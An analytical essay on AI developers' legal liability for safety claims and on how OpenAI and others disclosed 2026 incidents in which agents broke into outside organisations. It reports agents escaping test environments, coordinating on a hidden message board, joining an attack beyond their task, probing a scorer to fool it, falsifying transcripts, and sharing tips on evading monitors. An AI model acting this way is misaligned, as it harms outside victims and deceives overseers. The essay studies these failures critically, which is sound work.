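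California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its systems and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair practices and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be at most

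80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That would be trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts had counted individual pieces of marketing, which came to about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The state would find it harder to reach a large count for a claim OpenAI made in a few blog posts than for one it repeated in advertisements.

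AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page filing that began the case. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

At least eight other states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users by November, the Associated Press reported. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The suit also names Altman, and an executive who might be personally liable has a stronger reason to check what the company says.

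### Evidence on the day of the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against a claim without proving it false. Its rule, which dates from a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, is that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. This is called substantiation. How much evidence is reasonable depends on:

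- the type of product and the type of claim
- the harm if the claim is false, and the benefit if it is true
- the cost of getting evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field would expect

A company that states how much evidence it has must have at least that much. If a developer advertised that "tests show our model gives forbidden help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests", it would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence. If it made the claim in March after 100 trials and ran the other 2,900 in April, again without a failure, the claim would still have been unsubstantiated in March.

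The FTC has applied this rule to an AI company. In 2025 it alleged that Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the tool only on academic writing. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a model's refusals only in English and advertising them to customers who write in Swahili.

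The rule applies less clearly to a statement about the whole industry or the distant future. Altman's remark that he was "very confident" AI companies could develop the technology safely would probably count as an opinion, and few people would choose a chatbot because of something said in a conference speech. The rule applies more clearly to a claim on a product page that a model stays within its authorised scope, because the claim is specific and matters to a business deciding whether to give the model access to its systems.

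The FTC has begun to examine AI companies' claims. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that on 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

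Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* attributes most of these details to an Axios source. With both marketing materials and incident records, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation.

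The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead it obtains an order forbidding such claims, and the company then risks a penalty of more than $50,000 each time it breaks the order. A developer may therefore face little more than legal fees and bad publicity for its first unsupported safety claim.

### What investors can sue over

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which is part of a longer registration document. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that document contains a material false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They do not have to show that the company knew about the error or omission.

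Suppose an investor buys a newly issued share for $100 and the price is $70 when the investor sues over a false statement. The investor can claim $30, minus any part of the fall that the company shows had another cause. If investors hold 10 million such shares, their combined claims are worth up to $300 million, or 300 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

In a draft IPO prospectus reported on in September, Anthropic told investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also warned that dangerous abilities might be discovered only after a released model had caused a serious incident.

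The version that Anthropic later made public has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation. Altman's argument has a similar premise, that one developer's failure reduces trust in the others, but a warning to investors about what could happen doesn't show that it has happened.

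NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it could not guarantee that its safeguards were adequate, or that it would correctly identify the abilities it should restrict. A salesperson who told a customer that the safeguards could not fail would contradict what the company told its investors. A system card could still rate a risk as low without contradicting that statement, because a low rating is not a guarantee.

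A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because its filings had warned of possible security problems without mentioning one it had already discovered. Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers in August, and its prospectus warns that safeguards may be "inadvertently disabled", in NDTV Profit's paraphrase. If the prospectus doesn't mention the gap, investors could raise the same objection, although the company could answer that they already knew about it.

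Opinions get more protection, though it is not complete. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A developer that told investors "we believe our model's risk is low" without mentioning that its own testers had disagreed might be liable even if its executives believed the statement.

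In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Wang and Soni stressed that few if any companies had ever warned investors about possible human extinction. Both descriptions are fair, because the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild given that Anthropic's chief executive had recently called AI a possible risk to humanity as a whole.

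Securities law protects investors who lose money on shares. If a false safety claim led to deaths but the share price did not fall, investors would have almost nothing to claim. They might also have no case if a developer clearly warned of a harm and then caused it, because the company had told them about the risk.

### Other powers

Officials elsewhere have different powers to demand evidence and punish a company.

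| Power | What officials can demand | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, and access to the model for the European Commission's own evaluation | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, through a court |
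| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony | No fines, but a witness who lies or defies a subpoena can face prosecution |

The European Commission has the strongest combination of enforcement powers, which took effect for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can first ask a developer for information. If the answer is inadequate, or the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, it can then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. This lets it check a claim against the model instead of relying on the company's documents. A developer with $40 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion, including for giving the Commission misleading information. The Commission still has to find enough skilled staff for the testing, and an evaluation is of little use if it takes longer than the model stays on the market.

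New York's law resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents. Congress can act quickly and question an executive in public, but a hearing rarely allows time to examine a model. Hearings are most useful for getting a clear statement on the record, which an attorney general or an investor can later compare with the evidence.

Several American bills address who checks developers' claims. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could test, before anything goes wrong, whether a developer is following its framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have asked OpenAI to settle the ambiguous wording before the release. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment would make it easier to find out who had approved a bad claim, though it would not ensure that auditors were competent.

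An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would have rewarded developers for getting outside evidence, but it could also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier and made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

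A bill in the US House of Representatives concerns embedded evaluators. The value of such a law would depend on what it let the evaluators do, such as speak freely to any employee, which Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does not allow.

### Whether liability improves the evidence

People who favour liability say that a company will test more carefully if a false claim can cost it money. Critics reply that the company will say less or make vaguer claims. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commenter argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, particularly when their views go against prevailing opinion.

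Both effects are possible, and the size of the penalty helps determine which one wins. Suppose a developer can choose between three statements. A specific safety claim would bring in $10 million of business, and a vague one $6 million. Without new tests, the specific claim has a 20% chance of being false. Tests costing $1 million would cut that to 5%. Half of all false claims lead to a penalty, and nobody can penalise the vague one. The expected value of each choice, in millions of dollars, is then:

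| Choice | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $50 million | Penalty of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim without tests | 9.9 | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| Specific claim with tests | 9.0 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Vague claim | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With a $1 million penalty, the developer does best by making the specific claim and skipping the tests. At $50 million it pays for the tests, and at $200 million it makes only a vague claim. If a court would impose only SB 53's maximum for a single violation, the penalty is probably too small to change a developer's behavior much. A shareholder suit could cost a company enough to make it stop making specific claims.

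A good-faith exception would excuse a developer that tested properly and reasonably believed its claim. With this exception, a specific claim backed by tests is worth $9 million to the developer whatever the penalty, so it is still better than a vague claim when the penalty is $200 million. This gives developers a reason to collect evidence instead of keeping quiet. The FTC's substantiation rule has a similar effect because it is based on the evidence the company had at the time. The effect depends on courts and regulators demanding real evidence. If they accepted a day of weak testing as reasonable, developers would do no more than that.

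Court decisions support the critics' worry about vague wording. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in the American health insurer Cigna. The company had said it had policies and procedures for complying with the law, and the court thought such statements too general for investors to rely on. Five years earlier, the same court had let investors sue the Chinese solar panel maker JinkoSolar over a prospectus that described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock environmental teams but left out serious pollution problems. That description was specific enough to be misleading. A lawyer who read both cases might well advise an AI developer to say only that it has "robust safeguards", without describing how they work.

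Research is mixed on whether the risk of lawsuits makes companies disclose more. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner found that companies often announced bad earnings early, and argued that fear of lawsuits was one reason. But Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), found that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them. AI developers have less reason than these companies to reveal bad news early, because a hidden flaw in a model may never become public, whereas earnings come out within months whatever a company says.

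Evidence from AI companies is limited. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. That suggests a company may put its legal duties in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, where breaking them is less likely to bring a penalty. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up. The timing fits the critics' argument, but Anthropic gave other reasons that would explain the change without SB 53.

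Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that liability can make a company candid about danger. The company told investors that evaluation awareness limits its safety tests, even though this might put some of them off. But warnings are easy to make, and a company that lists every possible disaster is covered whichever one happens. The 93 pages contain little about how likely each disaster is, so they are much less useful than a system card for judging a particular model.

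Lawmakers can discourage vague safety claims by requiring specific disclosures. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to summarise their assessments and the results when they release a model. It does not require them to disclose the number of trials, the test conditions or the result that would have changed the company's mind, so a developer can still comply with a vague summary. Liability for conduct also helps, because a case like California's nuisance claim against OpenAI could succeed however carefully the company worded its promises.

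A developer that makes specific claims can protect itself by keeping a dated record of the evidence for each one. The record should include the model version, test results, staff objections and the name of the person who approved the wording. If a claim later proves false, the record can help show that it was reasonable when made. It will also show whether the company ignored a warning, so a developer that refuses to keep a record may already doubt its claims.

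## Correcting a claim that proves wrong

When something goes wrong, a developer that has kept a dated record of its evidence can tell which of its safety claims no longer hold. It then has to:

1. detect the failure
2. contain it, by stopping the model and cutting off any access it gained
3. tell the people harmed, so that they can protect themselves
4. tell the authorities
5. correct the published claim, with a date, in the place where people read it
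6. show what has changed before making a new claim of the same kind

The steps can overlap, and a victim may need a warning long before the developer understands what happened. In 2026 OpenAI had to answer for break-ins by its agents (models that operate software by themselves) at Hugging Face and at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It was slow to detect both, but it warned Hugging Face much more quickly than it warned the Australian government.

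### The Hugging Face breach by date

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates of the main events.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. |
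| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal service during the hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
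| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

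In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the break-in ended. Someone who read only OpenAI's post might think the company had detected its agents' activity while the break-in was still under way.

Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The worse failure came earlier. Staff had linked the message board to the hacking test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

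OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI could show whether the rule works by regularly publishing how many serious alerts it receives and how often staff pause a run.

### What OpenAI corrected

On 28 and 29 July, OpenAI added dated updates to its first report of the incident. It had said that a "pre-release model" took part, and now explained that this was an internal research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

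Dubach argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changing a published claim does not show that public reporting failed, but that changing it silently would be a failure. This is right, because if companies lose trust whenever they issue a correction, they will wait until they know everything before they report, and the people affected will hear too late.

On 28 July, OpenAI said that "based on our review to date" it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. In October, after far more searching, it still described that breach as the most severe it had found. The July statement would have been fair even if the search had turned up something worse, because OpenAI had limited it to what it had reviewed so far.

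OpenAI did less well with its claim about containment. The post of 21 July said that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", and none of the updates withdrew the phrase. The update of 28 July said that the test environment gave models no *direct* internet access. This was accurate, but it left out the indirect routes that agents had been finding since May. OpenAI described the earlier incidents in training at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and again in its report of 26 August. A full correction might have read:

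> On 21 July we called our test environment highly isolated. We withdraw that description. Since 26 May, agents had been reaching the internet from environments we meant to be closed, and one of our teams saw signs of it at the time. We have removed the service they used. We will not call a test environment isolated again until outside testers have tried and failed to get out of it.

Even that last sentence may be too strong. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A developer in that position can better support a claim about how quickly it will notice an escape than a claim that none will happen.

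### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI's report had 37 pages. METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

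The analysis also changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Locking away the answers would therefore not fix the whole problem, because agents could still make cheating look like honest work. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated already contained small falsified passages, so a developer that relies on transcripts to clear a model could be misled.

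OpenAI limited what the three researchers could examine. The researchers, who took no payment, spent six days on its premises and looked mostly at the events of 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's handling of the incident were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

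The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. The two documents therefore do not confirm each other on why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is the question that matters most for OpenAI's claims about oversight. Only OpenAI has investigated that question. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) questioned whether the company had limited an independent audit, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the audit's terms.

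### Incidents that outsiders found

In early September outside researchers reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site that anyone can edit, and had used its pages to swap tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The site's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, according to Fortune (2026), and the activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits from web addresses tied to OpenAI.

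OpenAI had not told the public. According to SiliconANGLE, it later explained that "historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", one to report in publications such as system cards. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through its security process instead, which is one reason the public heard about it within a day.

That explanation is plausible, but it shows a fault in the procedure. The moderators had to clean up their site whichever department at OpenAI handled the matter. A better rule would require disclosure whenever a model affects someone outside the company without their consent.

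Within days, researchers had traced similar activity to other sites, including a Vanderbilt University page and a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records but found cases that its reports left out, so its public account in late August was incomplete.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model entered a private Medicare statistics portal while searching for answers during a test. OpenAI says it saw no personal health records. The company discovered the access in August, while reviewing past incidents, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public about two weeks later.

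The government learned of the breach 84 days after the access. OpenAI found the breach in August, so it took between 44 and 74 days to discover it and the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A strict duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the second delay but would not have shortened the first. To shorten the first, a developer has to monitor its models as they work instead of searching old records after a scandal.

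The delay after discovery is harder to excuse, because OpenAI needed no further evidence to warn the portal's owner, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Services Australia did not know that it had suffered a breach. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, even though Hugging Face already knew about its own breach.

### What the hearing obtained

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear before it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

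Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reported that Kwon began with an apology, but that OpenAI had already apologised in a blog post and released his opening statement beforehand. The committee learned more from its questions than from his statement.

Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He called this "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

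Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. That counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted to hide the breach could probably have done so. It also means Australians cannot treat a lack of other reports as evidence that nothing else happened.

Under questioning by the committee, Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when it did not fully understand an incident. He said that the week before, it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Anyone can check the promise against the dates of future incidents. The New South Wales notice is only early evidence, because it is a single case and was sent days before a public hearing.

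Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. How strongly this suggests that there were none depends on what share of such breaches the search would catch.

### Other developers, and the hundred organisations

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first account, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security test after a configuration error gave the model internet access, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

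| Incident | Who found it | Time until the public knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 5 days | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, DseWiki | The site's moderators | More than 2 months | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Medicare | OpenAI | About 14 weeks | The Australian government |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Probably Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
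| Meta, one organisation | Not stated | Not stated | Meta |

The timing suggests that OpenAI's troubles prompted Anthropic's disclosure, though neither the press nor a government seems to have forced it. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed its transcripts after the Hugging Face breach. If one company's scandal makes another search its records, public disclosure also helps people the first company never harmed. But the earliest of Anthropic's incidents had gone unreported for longer than the Medicare breach had.

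Meta described its incident as similar to those at other companies. That may be accurate, but the public learns little from it. A useful notice would state when the breach happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the victim.

On 1 October OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Several outlets reported the figure, including CNA in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, but they all took it from the same OpenAI blog post. Their reports confirm that OpenAI made the claim but add no evidence that the figure is right.

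The figure counts the organisations that OpenAI had notified by 26 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) pointed out. Some of them may have suffered nothing worse than unwanted traffic. The figure could also be too low, because OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

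Each organisation can confirm its own notice but not the total. OpenAI could make the figure more useful by sorting the cases by severity, giving the delay for each and letting an outside assessor compare a sample with the company's logs. OpenAI deserves credit for the search, because it is expensive and can only add to the list of incidents the company has to admit.

### How aviation does it

An American airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, of an accident or certain serious incidents, and must preserve the wreckage and records. The agency decides what to investigate. Engineers from the manufacturer can help, since they know the aircraft best, but the agency's staff write the findings. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days.

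OpenAI met the spirit of the 30-day rule after the Hugging Face breach by publishing a first account within two weeks and a long one within seven weeks. The greater difference is who controls the investigation. METR has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggested that narrower inquiries could come first to establish the basic facts quickly.

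Aviation has a separate system for mistakes that do not end in an accident. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report them in confidence to NASA, the American space agency, which removes the names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

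AI developers may need this second system more than the first, because a crash is hard to hide, while the only clear record of an agent's break-in may be in the developer's own logs. An engineer who was uneasy about the decision of 27 June could have reported it to an outside body, which might have recognised the danger before the break-in. The protection should cover only the person who reports. If it also covered the company, a developer could escape the consequences of a false claim by reporting the incident that disproved it.

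The law would still have to require disclosure of serious breaches, because confidential reports do not warn victims. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, which the government is considering.

### Choosing not to make a claim

A developer can also hold back a model, or delay training it, until there is enough evidence to call the model safe. OpenAI has done this several times. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. In August it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer. In September, after an agent got past its internet controls, it announced a pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*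 (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits users set.

Anthropic's delay of pre-training from November to January was different because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

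These companies arguably deserve credit because the pauses set them back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reported that Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which could be useful whatever the reason for the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argued the opposite. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. It had disclosed the delay as a commercial risk in its October prospectus, before Amodei presented it as an act of responsibility in November.

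The prospectus is the best public evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there could expose Anthropic to lawsuits. For that reason, Tech Trenches accepted that the company had moved something. The prospectus put the delay at "more than a month" and attributed it to the need to protect the model's weights from theft. The essay also gave better alignment as a reason, but the prospectus did not, so that reason has weaker support.

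Announcing a pause is stronger evidence that a developer is careful if outsiders can check the pause. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful. Suppose also that, when outsiders can check, careful developers would announce a pause in 60% of cases like this one and careless developers in 20%, because a real pause costs them money. An announcement should then raise the listener's estimate to 75%. If nobody can check, careless developers can announce pauses that cost them nothing, and might do so in 50% of cases. An announcement would then raise the estimate only to about 55%.

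An outside assessor working within the company could close much of this gap by recording when a training run is due to start and later confirming when it actually started. Neither date would reveal anything about how to build the model.

Even if everyone believes a company's pause is sincere, the pause is evidence about the company, not its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. If he is right, a six-week pause would barely change the risk. A pause also would not answer the complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

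When a pause ends, the developer has to make the claim it had put off. By December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 would count most in OpenAI's favour if it published GPT-6.2's results on the tests GPT-6.1 had failed. Readers could then see whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

Anthropic will face the same question in January. Amodei has admitted that the company's precautions in the autumn fell short of what its next model required, an admission more candid than most safety claims. Others will be able to judge whether the six weeks were enough only if Anthropic publishes the standard, and its evidence for meeting it, before training begins.
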